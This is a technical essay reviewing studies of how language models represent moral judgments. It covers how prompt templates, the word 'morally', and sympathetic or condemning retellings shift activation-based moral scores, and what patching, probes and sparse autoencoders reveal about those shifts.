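The differences in scores between questions may be meaningful, though. Most people would say that divorce is allowed, but few would call it exemplary. Suppose divorce scored 2 on five of the questions and −2 on the other five, while travel scored 0 on all ten. Both would average 0, which would hide that the score for divorce depends entirely on the question. Because the ten questions include "Is it polite to", the average also partly measures manners, and a different set of questions could change how the same verbs rank.

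Averaging can hide a change of direction in the same way. If each of the ten questions had its own moral direction, all of equal length and with 60 degrees between any two, every direction would lie about 42 degrees from their average. A score along the average direction would retain 74% of the moral gap in every question, so it would work fairly well for all of them even though no two shared a direction.

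### The same questions in other languages

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, machine-translated the verbs and completed questions into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese, and edited some of the translations. Scores from encoders tuned for sentence comparison correlated with the original human ratings at 0.74 to 0.86. When the researchers averaged the token activations of untuned models instead, ten of the fifteen correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.2. Even with the same questions and verbs, agreement with human ratings therefore depended on how the model turned tokens into a sentence vector.

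Hämmerl and colleagues argue that the method works because only the verb changes within a template, which leaves the value judgment as the most salient difference. This can only be part of the explanation, because the verbs must also differ mainly in moral standing. One set of random English verbs produced no moral axis, even though those verbs also appeared in fixed templates.

The axis also worked less well outside its template. To get coherent scores for a standard questionnaire about moral values, Hämmerl and colleagues had to simplify items, remove negations and sometimes reverse the sign of the score, which they describe as a type of prompt engineering. Even then, the statement that it is better to do good than to do bad scored between −0.55 and slightly above zero, depending on the model and language.

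### Five templates for wellbeing

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, compared templates directly. Their scores measure how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, which is related to morality but isn't the same as whether someone acted rightly. They used about 14,000 training pairs and 5,000 test pairs from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday scenarios with human judgments. The task is to pick the more pleasant scenario in each pair, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy. In one pair, a new toothbrush has soft bristles in the first scenario and hurts the buyer's gums in the second.

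Each scenario was embedded in five forms. The first was the scenario alone. The second was an instruction to consider how pleasant the scenario was at that instant, and the third was a question about how pleasant it was. The last two were unfinished comparisons that quoted the scenario and ended with "is better than" or "is more pleasant than".

They then compared scenarios S and T in two ways. If f puts a scenario into a template, H gives its embedding, and P normalises the result and projects it onto the principal components, the two modes are

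single: φ(S, T) = P(H(f(S))) − P(H(f(T)))

paired: φ(S, T) = P(H(f(S)) − H(f(T)))

A logistic regression used φ to choose between S and T. With only one component, the regression used the human labels for little more than setting which end of that component counted as pleasant.

Subtraction removes whatever the template adds to both scenarios. In the notation introduced earlier, with m now standing for pleasantness,

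h(S, f) − h(T, f) = [m(S) − m(T)]·v(f) + r(S, f) − r(T, f)

This removes the shared term c(f) and, unlike centring by format, works for a single pair. But it only compares the two scenarios and can't show how pleasant either one is. It also doesn't remove any change that the template makes to v(f), or to one scenario more than the other.

Single mode also cancels the shared offset, because it subtracts one scenario's score from the other's. But it fits the PCA to individual scenarios, which vary in topic and length as well as pleasantness. Paired mode fits the PCA to differences between scenarios. When both scenarios are about a new toothbrush, most of the effect of that shared topic cancels, so less irrelevant variation can influence the first component.

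The measured benefit of paired mode was small. On average it did at least as well as single mode in every model family, but Freire and colleagues have only low confidence that it helps. The earlier *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) was more positive. It used seven templates, two of which put both scenarios into one prompt, and reported a best accuracy of 73.7% in paired mode against 68.4% in single mode. The 2024 paper instead highlights 73.9% in single mode, using the bare scenario and one component of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. That is close to the 74.6% of a BERT model fine-tuned on the full set of labelled training pairs, so a moderately accurate score didn't require a question.

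According to the 2023 account, the template still substantially affected accuracy, and a template that helped one model could hurt another.

### Why one component is more exposed to the template

In the 2024 paper, accuracy generally varied less across templates as Freire and colleagues kept more components. The main exception was DeBERTa, a family of Microsoft models, whose accuracy varied more with ten components than with one. The researchers suspect that DeBERTa performed too poorly with so few components for the templates to make much difference.

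The general pattern arises because PCA orders components by variance, regardless of which one is about pleasantness. Suppose pleasantness and length are uncorrelated, with variances of 3.1 and 3. The first component is then pleasantness. If a new template lowers the variance of pleasantness to 2.9, the first component becomes length, and accuracy may fall to chance even though the embeddings contain nearly as much information about pleasantness as before.

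A template can also turn the first component gradually. If the template introduces a covariance of 0.1 between the two features and leaves their variances at 3.1 and 3, the component turns by about 32 degrees. With variances of 6 and 3, the same covariance would turn it by about 2 degrees. A first component that explains much more variance than the second is therefore less sensitive to the template, which is useful only if the component measures what it is meant to measure.

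Logistic regression on 300 components largely avoids this problem because it is fitted to labels. If pleasantness drops from the first component to the second, the regression puts its weight on the second. The best accuracy with 300 components was 81.84%. But Freire and colleagues refitted the components and weights for each template, so stable accuracy shows that the embeddings still contain information about pleasantness when the template changes. Accuracy would be just as stable if the direction that encodes pleasantness had changed. To test whether the direction stayed the same, they would have had to apply one template's weights to another template's embeddings.

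With one component, larger DeBERTa models could be less accurate than smaller ones, but with 300 components, accuracy never fell as models grew within a family. Freire and colleagues consider the 300-component result more representative, partly because it varies less across templates.

### From sentence encoders to generative models

Schramowski and colleagues couldn't look for a moral direction in GPT-3 because OpenAI gave outside users only its text output. Instead, they asked it questions in a prompt with two worked examples, and its answers matched the majority human verdict 86.48% of the time. Researchers could later look for a moral direction in generative models with downloadable weights, but the template mattered in a different way for those models.

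In BERT, attention runs in both directions, so the words of a question can affect the activations for the action whether they come before or after it, and the sentence embedding combines all of these activations. In a generative model, a question placed after the scenario can affect only the activations that follow the scenario, including the one at the last token, where researchers usually read the score.

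Words can be scored without a template. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) takes directions for 28 contrasts, such as kind–cruel, from the table of starting vectors that a model looks up for its tokens. The projections of single words onto these directions correlate highly with human ratings. The model looks up these vectors before it processes any context, so a question cannot affect them, and "kill" has the same vector in "kill time" and "kill people".

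Most work on whole scenarios, including that of Yu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, has replaced the unsupervised axis with labelled examples. The labels determine the contrast, which no longer has to be the largest source of variance. These newer methods also omit the ten-question average, and a score from a single prompt includes the effect of that prompt's wording.

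## The same phrases with and without the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues compared the same phrases with and without the word "morally" in 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Seven are base models and the other seven are their instruction-tuned versions.

They chose the word "morally" because, when every test prompt ends in "is morally", it is unclear what a component of the model responds to. Suppose a component affects whether the model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". It may respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct (including judgments about manners or prudence), or to the word "morally", whatever comes before it.

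### Three kinds of pair and two endings

Liga and colleagues wrote minimal pairs of short phrases, one better and one worse. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. The normative pairs use another standard, such as etiquette, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. For example, someone might greet or avoid the host of a party. The descriptive pairs contain no conduct to judge. One describes a harvest after steady rain or severe drought.

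Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 met a criterion set in advance. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. The annotators also rated how far the difference between the two versions of a pair was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the normative pairs 0.2. Both versions of a pair have the same number of tokens, so every token in one has a counterpart in the other.

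The main prompts begin with two example sentences, which call a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad. The phrase follows, and then either "is morally" or just "is". The examples make an evaluative word more likely to come next. In early tests on Llama-3.2-1B with prompts ending in just "is", evaluative words received 2% to 16% of the probability without the examples and 31% to 63% with them.

The answer score S is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". A pair's gap is S for the better version minus S for the worse one. The table gives medians over the 14 models.

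| Kind of pair | Gap with "morally" | Gap without it | Probability of the 28 words with "morally" | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Normative | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Descriptive | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Adding the word "morally" widens the moral gap by about 41%, hardly changes the normative gap and narrows the descriptive gap by about 42%. A constant offset would not change any of the gaps, so the format interacts with the kind of phrase. This could mislead someone studying whether models judge moral matters more strongly than manners or prudence, because the moral gap is 45% larger than the normative one with the word and only 4% larger without it.

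Some of the interaction is reasonable, since "morally" suits a cruel act better than a poor harvest. Some of it comes from how often the model uses any of the 28 words. But the total probability of those words rises by only 27% for moral pairs, too little to explain the whole increase in the gap.

### Attention heads and the choice of controls

To find out which attention heads produce these gaps in the models' answers, Liga and colleagues used activation patching, which overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention step in each layer. For each head, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced that head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded how much S changed.

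Patching reveals only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" can locate the parts of a model that handle the landmark, but not the parts that handle English, because both prompts are in English. The choice of prompts therefore limits what a result can show, which caused trouble in the first search for moral heads.

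That search used 73 moral pairs ending in "is morally" and 32 descriptive controls with endings such as "is typically". In Llama-3.2-1B, nearly all heads had larger effects on the moral pairs, by a factor of 2.25 on average, and the difference was significant for 442 of the 512 heads (86%). It is unlikely that so many heads specialise in morality. When the researchers compared the moral pairs with 81 normative pairs that also ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words, the factor fell to 1.03.

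The original controls had therefore made the heads look far more specific to moral content than they were. Those controls differed from the moral pairs in ending, answer words and subject, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. It does rule out moral content as the cause, because the normative pairs had little of it and produced effects just as large. *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* (Liga and Yu, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, used neutral prompts about the weather and the capital of France as controls. A moral probe trained to distinguish "is morally" prompts from such sentences would have the same problem, because it could separate the two groups by their endings alone.

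Liga and colleagues also stopped comparing raw effects. For each pair, they divided the absolute effect of each head by the sum over all heads:

share of head h = |effect of h| / Σ |effect of each head|

A head's share of the summed effects on a pair stays the same when all the effects on that pair grow by the same factor. For example, if three heads have effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on one pair and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 on another, the first head's raw effect doubles but its share is 50% both times.

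They then took the ten heads per model that had looked most moral in the first search and tested them on the 227 new pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on normative pairs (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as no meaningful difference. The heads seem to be involved in evaluation in general, with or without the word "morally".

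Replacing these heads' outputs with averages also reduced the moral gap, by a median of 23% with the cue word and 18% without it. The normative gap shrank slightly more (28% and 21%). The effect carried over to text the researchers hadn't written, 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. There, removing the heads cut the difference in mean score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. Most of this loss was a change in the scale of the scores, since their ranking suffered less. The median AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.86 with one prompt and from 0.93 to 0.87 with another.

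### A direction that moves every verdict

Using half of the moral and normative pairs, Liga and colleagues computed the difference between the mean activations of the better and worse versions. They then added this vector to the last token's activation, three quarters of the way through the layers, for the other half and for the descriptive pairs. In all 14 models, with and without "morally", this raised the scores of both versions of a pair, typically by 70% to 150% of the gap between the two scores.

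If a prompt format shifted activations along this direction, the moral readout would rise and the model's answers would become more approving. That shift would be hard to dismiss as measurement error, although a format could also change the readout by shifting activations along directions that don't affect the answers.

Directions computed separately from moral and from normative pairs had cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 with each other. Each moral direction was computed from at most 80 pairs, so sampling error may have lowered these values. Each cosine compares the two kinds of pair within one prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the direction with "morally" matches the direction without it.

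The study's closest test of a direction in a new format applied one computed from the original "is morally" pairs to ETHICS scenarios. The direction separated acceptable from unacceptable conduct with an AUROC of 0.67 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B. That is better than chance but well below the models' own answers in the later ETHICS test, whose medians were 0.89 to 0.93. The scenarios are first-person sentences, while the pairs are short phrases, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing "morally" alone.

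### Features that respond to the word

Some researchers read moral content from activations using a sparse autoencoder instead of a single direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set called a dictionary. If a feature has a large weight mainly on moral text, researchers might label it "moral" and use its weight as a score.

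Liga and colleagues had 14 dictionaries for seven of the models. In each they found between 37 and 222 features that separated moral pairs ending in "is morally" from neutral pairs that mostly ended in "is typically". For 91 such features in Llama-3.2-1B, they then swapped the endings and measured the average weight:

| | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or a similar word |
|---|---|---|
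| Moral phrases | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral phrases | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Neutral phrases with "morally" score, on average, nearly 14 times as high as moral phrases with "typically". The ending accounts for about 91% of the variance among the four averages, the content for 6% and their interaction for 4% (the total is 101% because of rounding). These percentages leave out differences between individual phrases, so they overstate how much a single phrase's score depends on the ending. Still, these features tell the two groups apart mostly by detecting the word "morally".

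The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 dictionaries. With "morally" at the end, the features' average weight on descriptive phrases was 70% to 99% of their weight on moral phrases. Removing the word reduced their weight on moral phrases to 1% to 33% of its former value.

The next table gives results for more endings, which show what the features depend on. The middle column gives the features' weight on moral phrases relative to their weight with the ending "is morally", as a median over the ten dictionaries from deeper layers. The last column is based on a new search for features that separate moral from normative pairs. It counts the dictionaries in which there were more of these features than features that separate any two kinds of norm from the other two. The comparison is needed because any two groups of phrases differ in something.

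| Prompt after the two examples | Weight of the original features | Dictionaries in which moral pairs stand apart |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase + "is morally" | 1 | 12 of 14 |
| Phrase + "is ethically" | 0.79 | 7 of 14 |
| Phrase + "is socially" | 0.50 | 2 of 14 |
| Phrase + "is logically" | 0.31 | 0 of 14 |
| "Morally speaking," + phrase + "is" | 0.18 | 9 of 14 |
| Phrase + "is" | 0.16 | 3 of 14 |

"Morally speaking" at the start of the prompt means much the same as "morally" at the end, but it leaves the original features almost as inactive as no cue does. The features respond to the word at the token where the researcher reads them, so rephrasing the question this way would lower a score built from them by about four fifths. The separation between moral and normative pairs, however, grows stronger with a moral word at either end. This may be partly because the word suits the kind of judgment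 being made. "Socially" suits judgments of etiquette, and the etiquette pairs were separated in five dictionaries when the prompt ended with "socially", but in none when it ended with "morally".

The same problem occurs outside morality. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that respond more to step-by-step reasoning than to other text. Inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the candidate features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026), an observational study of 54 moral prompts, likewise found vocabulary from the prompts' settings in the labels of prominent groups of neurons.

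The activations may have moral content despite these results. The dictionaries reproduce each activation fairly well but miss most of the difference between the two versions of a pair. When the prompt includes "morally", 13 of the 14 dictionaries reconstruct a difference that is further from the true one than a vector of zeros would be. A linear classifier on the full activations did much better, identifying which of the five standards a phrase fell under in 91% of cases without the word and 89% with it (medians over the models; guessing would give 20%). Liga and colleagues fitted the classifier separately for each ending, as Freire and colleagues did for each template, so the similar accuracy can't show that the direction stayed the same.

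### A large offset and a later verdict

Liga and colleagues used a different method on the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. They estimated from each layer's activation which words the model was about to produce, using a linear approximation of the remaining layers. Without the word "morally", the estimated probability of words such as "morality" and "ethics" already separated moral from normative pairs with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 at the best layer.

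With "morally" in the prompt, the words for the moral standard were more probable than those for the other four standards on nearly every pair, including pairs about manners. Labelling each phrase by its most probable standard would therefore have marked almost all of them as moral. Yet the same probabilities ranked moral pairs above normative ones with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.96. The word seems to add a large offset that ruins the classification but preserves most of the ranking, though the lower AUROC suggests the offset isn't perfectly constant.

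Adding "morally" also means that the difference between good and bad conduct reaches the last token at a later layer. To measure this, the researchers copied the last token's entire activation from the better phrase's run into the worse phrase's run, one layer at a time. At early layers, the last token holds little information about the phrase, so the copy hardly changes the answer. The first layer at which copying recovered half of the gap between the two runs' answers was at 53% of the model's depth without "morally" and 67% with it (medians over the models). Moral and normative pairs reached that point at almost the same layer.

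In a model with 32 layers, these depths are roughly layers 17 and 21. A researcher who reads moral scores at layer 19 in both formats might therefore find smaller differences between scenarios when the prompt includes "morally" and wrongly conclude that the word weakens the model's moral representation. The same differences would appear a few layers later. The delay could be shorter for a probe, because patching measures what affects the answer and a probe may pick up information before the model uses it. Comparing formats over a range of layers would still be sensible.

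When Liga and colleagues decoded intermediate activations into words, the results for both versions of a pair often shifted towards negative words in the late layers, then recovered before the output. With the cue, most of this shift was common to the two versions. They base no claim on it, but a score read during the shift would make a single phrase look worse than the model's final answer does, while the difference within the pair would be less affected.

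### When nothing asks for a judgment

The simplest prompt in the study is just the phrase followed by "is", without example sentences, a question or the word "morally". Most natural continuations aren't verdicts, and the 28 answer words together receive only 2% to 3% of the probability. Still, the models favoured the positive words more for the better version than for the worse one in a median of 97% of moral pairs, 94% of normative pairs and 97% of descriptive pairs.

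The score S would almost miss this. Let T be the total probability of the 28 words and p the fraction of it that goes to the positive ones. Then

S = Tp − T(1 − p) = T(2p − 1)

so every difference in S shrinks in proportion to T. Liga and colleagues used a log ratio for this prompt instead:

LD = ln[Tp / (T(1 − p))] = ln[p / (1 − p)]

T cancels in LD. Suppose p is 0.8 for the better version and 0.3 for the worse one. The gap in S is 0.75 when T = 0.75 and only 0.03 when T = 0.03, while the gap in LD is 2.23 in both cases. For a closer pair, with p at 0.6 and 0.4, the same drop in T shrinks the gap in S from 0.30 to 0.012. The study required a gap of 0.02 to count a pair as showing any preference, so this pair would drop out of the analysis at the lower T.

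A drop in T therefore changes the scale of S, and if T also varies from phrase to phrase, the change becomes an interaction. Patching experiments have the same weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a word's logit (the model's raw score for the word, before conversion to a probability) may raise its probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the choice between probability and logit difference changed which token positions appeared to matter most.

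With only one word on each side, the log ratio has a simple relation to the linear readouts discussed so far. Each logit is a weighted sum of the final activation's coordinates, after the model has rescaled it. Subtracting the logit of "wrong" from that of "right" gives

ln P(right) − ln P(wrong) = (u_right − u_wrong)·h

where h is the rescaled activation and u_right and u_wrong are the model's own weights for the two words. This is a projection onto a direction, except that the direction comes from the model's vocabulary and not from labelled examples. With 14 words on each side the relation is no longer exactly linear.

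The log ratio removes only the effect of T, so LD would still rise for all phrases if a format made every positive word more likely relative to every negative one. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a difference between two logits can grow because the first rises or because the second falls, and they advise checking each separately. When the answer words have 2% of the probability, LD compares words that the model would rarely produce, so it is evidence of a leaning more than of a verdict.

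The ten heads from the earlier tests matter in this prompt too. Removing them reduced the moral gap by 24% and the normative gap by 22%, measured by LD, against 3% for random heads. They mattered less consistently when the model had to choose between the two versions, labelled A and B, with no evaluative word in the prompt or the answer. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for one letter. The models chose the better version for a median of 90% of pairs, but for moral pairs, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing each of 20 random sets in only 6 of the 14 models. In some models, the preference seems to have depended on different components in this format.

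### Raw text only

The patching effects had a similar distribution across heads in the base and instruction-tuned versions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. But the instruction-tuned models received raw text, so this similarity applies only to sentence completion. In a chat template, the last token would no longer be "morally" or "is", and features that depend so heavily on the last token might well respond differently. The study did not test whether the heads or the shared direction would work the same way in a chat template.

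## One event told sympathetically and condemningly

In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) kept the question fixed and varied how the event was told. They took 100 moral dilemmas from two fictional series, 50 from *Attack on Titan* and 50 from *Game of Thrones*, and prepared sympathetic, condemning and abstract tellings of each, all 400 to 900 characters long. Their main test compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They also measured the effect in nine other instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

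The model has to say whether the actions are justified, and the score is the gap between two logits at the last token:

score = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

In the tuned Gemma model, the average score was about −12 for the condemning tellings, −8 for the abstract ones and 0.1 for the sympathetic ones. A score of −12 means "No" is about 160,000 times as probable as "Yes", while at 0.1 the two are almost equally probable.

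Some of the −8 may come from a general leaning towards the word "No" rather than from condemnation. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a yes–no bias in language models. According to 404 Media, people don't show this bias, and fine-tuning may have introduced it. Asking whether the actions were wrong would reveal such a leaning, because it would swap the meanings of "Yes" and "No". Subtracting one telling's score from another's cancels the leaning if it is equally strong in both.

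### The framing direction and the judgment direction

Konrad and colleagues compare two vectors. The framing direction is a difference of means, computed at each layer from the activations h at the last token:

δ_frame = mean h (sympathetic) − mean h (condemning)

The judgment direction comes from the model's own output weights for the two answer words:

δ_judge = u_Yes − u_No

Unlike a usual moral direction, the framing direction separates two tellings of the same events, so a murder and a rescue could both lie at its sympathetic end. The judgment direction is closer to a moral readout because, like the earlier one for "right" and "wrong", it turns the final, rescaled activation into the gap between two logits. The projection of δ_frame onto δ_judge after the final layer is therefore the average shift in the score. At earlier layers, the projection is only a rough guide to that shift because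 later layers can still change the activation.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a probe that tells sympathetic from condemning tellings | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Cosine of framing and judgment directions at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Average rise in the Yes–No gap from condemning to sympathetic | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Dilemmas in which the gap rises | 51% | 83% |

Konrad and colleagues conclude from these figures that the base model already represents the framing but doesn't use it in its judgment, and that instruction tuning connects the two. They stress that the cosine between the framing and judgment directions is 8.4 times as large in the tuned model, but that ratio means little because the base value is close to zero. Unrelated word pairs such as "cat" and "dog" reached cosines of 0.03 to 0.05 with the framing direction in the tuned model, so the base model's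 0.04 is within the noise. The tuned model's 0.31 is well above it, but still corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees, so most of the average difference between the tellings is perpendicular to the judgment direction.

The high probe accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. Each probe was tested on dilemmas left out of its training, but sympathetic and condemning tellings probably use different words whatever the dilemma. Shi (2026) checked for this problem in *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of two ways of asking moral questions. A classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds of question perfectly, as did a probe on the activations. On newly written questions, the word-count classifier's accuracy fell to 50% and the probe's to 59%. Konrad and colleagues report no word-count baseline. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier version of their project with 40 dilemmas, reports a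 peak accuracy of 80% after controlling for writing style.

### A large average shift that varies widely between dilemmas

The three average scores look like offsets, as if each telling moved every dilemma up or down by a fixed amount. The uncertainty in the average shows otherwise. Konrad and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 9.48 to 14.82 for the tuned model's mean shift. Such an interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of dilemmas. Hence

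standard error ≈ (14.82 − 9.48)/(2 × 1.96) ≈ 1.36

standard deviation ≈ 1.36 × √100 ≈ 13.6

The shift in score between the sympathetic and condemning tellings varies widely across dilemmas. Its standard deviation is larger than its mean of 12.18, so it is not a constant offset. The median shift is only 6.83, because a minority of dilemmas with very large shifts raise the mean. In 17 dilemmas, the sympathetic telling gets the lower score.

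In the variance split introduced earlier, the offset between the two tellings contributes (12.18/2)², or about 37, and the interaction contributes more, at (13.6/2)², or about 46. Some of the interaction may reflect accidents of wording, since each dilemma has only one sympathetic and one condemning text.

Konrad and colleagues don't report how much the dilemmas' scores vary within a telling, so the shift between tellings can't be fully compared with the differences between dilemmas. If the shift has a standard deviation of 13.6 logits, the difference between two randomly chosen dilemmas changes from one telling to the other with a standard deviation of about 19 logits (13.6 × √2). The dilemmas would keep their ranking only if their scores typically differed by much more than that.

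The shift also varies widely between dilemmas in the other nine tuned models. Their average shifts range from 3.6 to 17.75 logits, and the same calculation gives standard deviations of about 3 to 17. In seven of the nine, the standard deviation is smaller than the average shift, so the offset is larger than the interaction. Konrad and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B as an outlier because its shift is only 3.6, even though its framing and judgment directions reach a cosine of 0.25. They suggest that this model amplifies the effect less, but its logits may simply vary less. Relative to the spread between dilemmas, Llama's shift (about 1.2 standard deviations) is larger than Gemma-3-4B's (0.9).

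Konrad and colleagues read through all 100 dilemmas, without looking at the scores, to see who narrates them. In 15 of the 17 reversed cases, the sympathetic telling is a wrongdoer's own account, for instance by an abusive parent, a war criminal or an executioner. Without those 15 dilemmas, the average shift rises to 15.22 and 98% of the shifts are positive. The average for the 15 must then be

(100 × 12.18 − 85 × 15.22)/15 ≈ −5

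Subtracting the overall average of 12.18 from the sympathetic scores to correct for an offset would make these cases worse, turning a difference of −5 into one of about −17. Separating the wrongdoers' accounts from the rest explains about 28% of the variance in the shifts, so those accounts don't explain most of the interaction. The standard deviation within the two groups is still about 11.5 logits.

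Konrad and colleagues see the reversals as a kind of robustness, since a plainly wrong act still scores as wrong even when the wrongdoer tells the story. They warn that tests that use such narrators would underestimate how much framing affects a model. A first-person account may also work as a confession, making the wrongdoing clearer than a bystander's account would.

These results don't show whether the direction that separates justified from unjustified conduct changes between tellings. The cosines of 0.04 and 0.31 compare a framing direction with a judgment direction within one model, and the judgment direction is the same for every telling because it comes from the output weights. Testing for a change would require fitting a separate direction for each telling, using acts labelled as justified or unjustified.

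### Whether the base model was judging anything

The base model's interval runs from −0.09 to 0.16, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.64 logits. With so small a spread, the average is near zero because the gap between "Yes" and "No" hardly changes between the two tellings, not because large shifts in opposite directions cancel.

That could mean that the framing doesn't affect the base model's moral judgment, as Konrad and colleagues believe. It could also mean that the base model isn't making a moral judgment, since the most likely continuation of the prompt might be a comment, another question or the next part of the story rather than an answer. The study has no positive control, such as a comparison between a rescue and a murder, to show that the base model's Yes–No gap changes with moral content at all.

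Such a check would also rule out a technical fault. Konrad and colleagues warn that the usual way of loading Gemma-3 can silently give it random output weights, which produces cosines indistinguishable from noise at every layer. They used a loader that avoids the problem, but the base model's cosines do not exceed 0.052 at any layer, so it would have been reassuring to see that the model answers properly.

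Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, took more precautions in a study of whether models act on their own moral judgments. When base and tuned models chose between lettered options, the study treated a model as not engaging with the options if the letters together received less than half of the probability. The study also gave each tuned model a system prompt ordering it to choose the wrong action, which showed how large an effect the test could detect. *Value Entanglement* (2026) compares base and tuned models only through their activations because base models do poorly on questions that ask for a rating.

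There is good evidence that base models can use moral content in their answers when given a suitable prompt. The seven base models that Liga and colleagues tested favoured positive words for the better act when they completed a sentence. Instruction tuning often reduced the total size of the attention heads' effects on moral pairs, with changes ranging from −48% in Llama-3.2-1B to +20% in Qwen2.5-14B.

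Yu and colleagues studied seven base models and their tuned versions. In every base model, they found a direction for each of five moral concerns that separated posts about that concern from other text. Tuning strengthened some of these directions and weakened others. For example, the separation increased for care in Llama-3.1-8B but decreased for all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B. The abstract of *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* similarly reports that base models already have a moral subspace (a small set of directions), which the supervised stage of instruction tuning reshapes.

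Yu and colleagues also added their moral directions to the activations and measured how the models' answers to a questionnaire on moral values changed. The answers changed in base models too. In the Qwen models, the effect was two to four times as large before instruction tuning as after it, while in Llama-3.1-8B tuning more than tripled it. Changing the answers by adding a vector doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that vector, but these results make it unlikely that base models in general lack any connection between moral directions and answers. The framing effect in the ten tuned models is well supported, but the claim that instruction tuning created it rests on a single pair of models and one kind of prompt.

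### How the telling reaches the answer

To locate where the shift arises in the tuned Gemma model, Konrad and colleagues used activation patching. They copied the last token's activation at layer 20 from the run on one telling into the run on the other and measured how much of the difference in score this recovered. Replacing a sympathetic activation with a condemning one recovered 89% of the difference on average, and the reverse recovered 52%. These averages exclude 17 dilemmas whose scores differed by less than 2 logits, because dividing by a small difference gives unstable percentages. Excluding differences below 4 logits lowered the averages to 79% and 23%.

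Konrad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the model's leaning towards "No", which would make the score easier to push down than up. The replaced activation carries everything that differs between the tellings, including any facts that only one of them mentions. Patching can therefore show that most of the difference has reached the last token by layer 20, but not which part of it matters.

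The researchers then looked for the attention heads whose outputs pushed the sympathetic tellings furthest towards "Yes". Replacing the outputs of the top ten with their averages cut the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04 logits. Doing the same to ten random heads changed it by 0.23 logits on average. The researchers chose the heads and measured this reduction on the same 100 dilemmas, so it may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

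Another experiment removed whole directions from the activations. The four main directions were those along which the tellings differed most.

| What the researchers removed | Reduction at layer 20 | Reduction at layer 25 | Reduction at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment direction | 20% | 65% | 81% |
| Four main directions of difference between tellings | 76% | 99% | 94% |
| The same four, first made perpendicular to the judgment direction | 82% | 82% | 52% |
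| Four random directions (largest of 20 attempts) | 23% | 5% | 29% |

At layer 20, removing the judgment direction does no more damage than removing random directions. The information that will later shift the answer is already present at this layer, almost entirely in other directions. A moral score read along the judgment direction would therefore barely differ between the sympathetic and condemning versions at layer 20, but would include most of the effect at layer 28. A stable score at one layer is thus weak evidence that the model's judgment is stable.

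*Shingeki no Features* also reports that adding the average framing direction to the activations recovered less than 5% of the gap in judgment. If a sympathetic telling added the same vector to every dilemma's activation, and later layers processed that vector the same way each time, this should have recovered far more. Like the large interaction, this result suggests that no single correction vector would remove the effect.

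### What changes besides the framing

Konrad and colleagues describe the three tellings as framings of the same event. Their published examples differ in more than tone.

One dilemma from *Attack on Titan* concerns a man who unleashes a weapon that will kill about 80% of the world's population. In the sympathetic version, he explains that every nation has agreed to exterminate his people and that he found no other way to stop them. A refugee boy killed by the weapon narrates the condemning version. He knows nothing of the conflict, so the threat of extermination is missing from his account. The abstract version restores the threat but adds that a smaller demonstration of the weapon would have been enough militarily, which contradicts what the man says. This difference matters because whether the act was justified depends heavily on whether a less destructive option existed.

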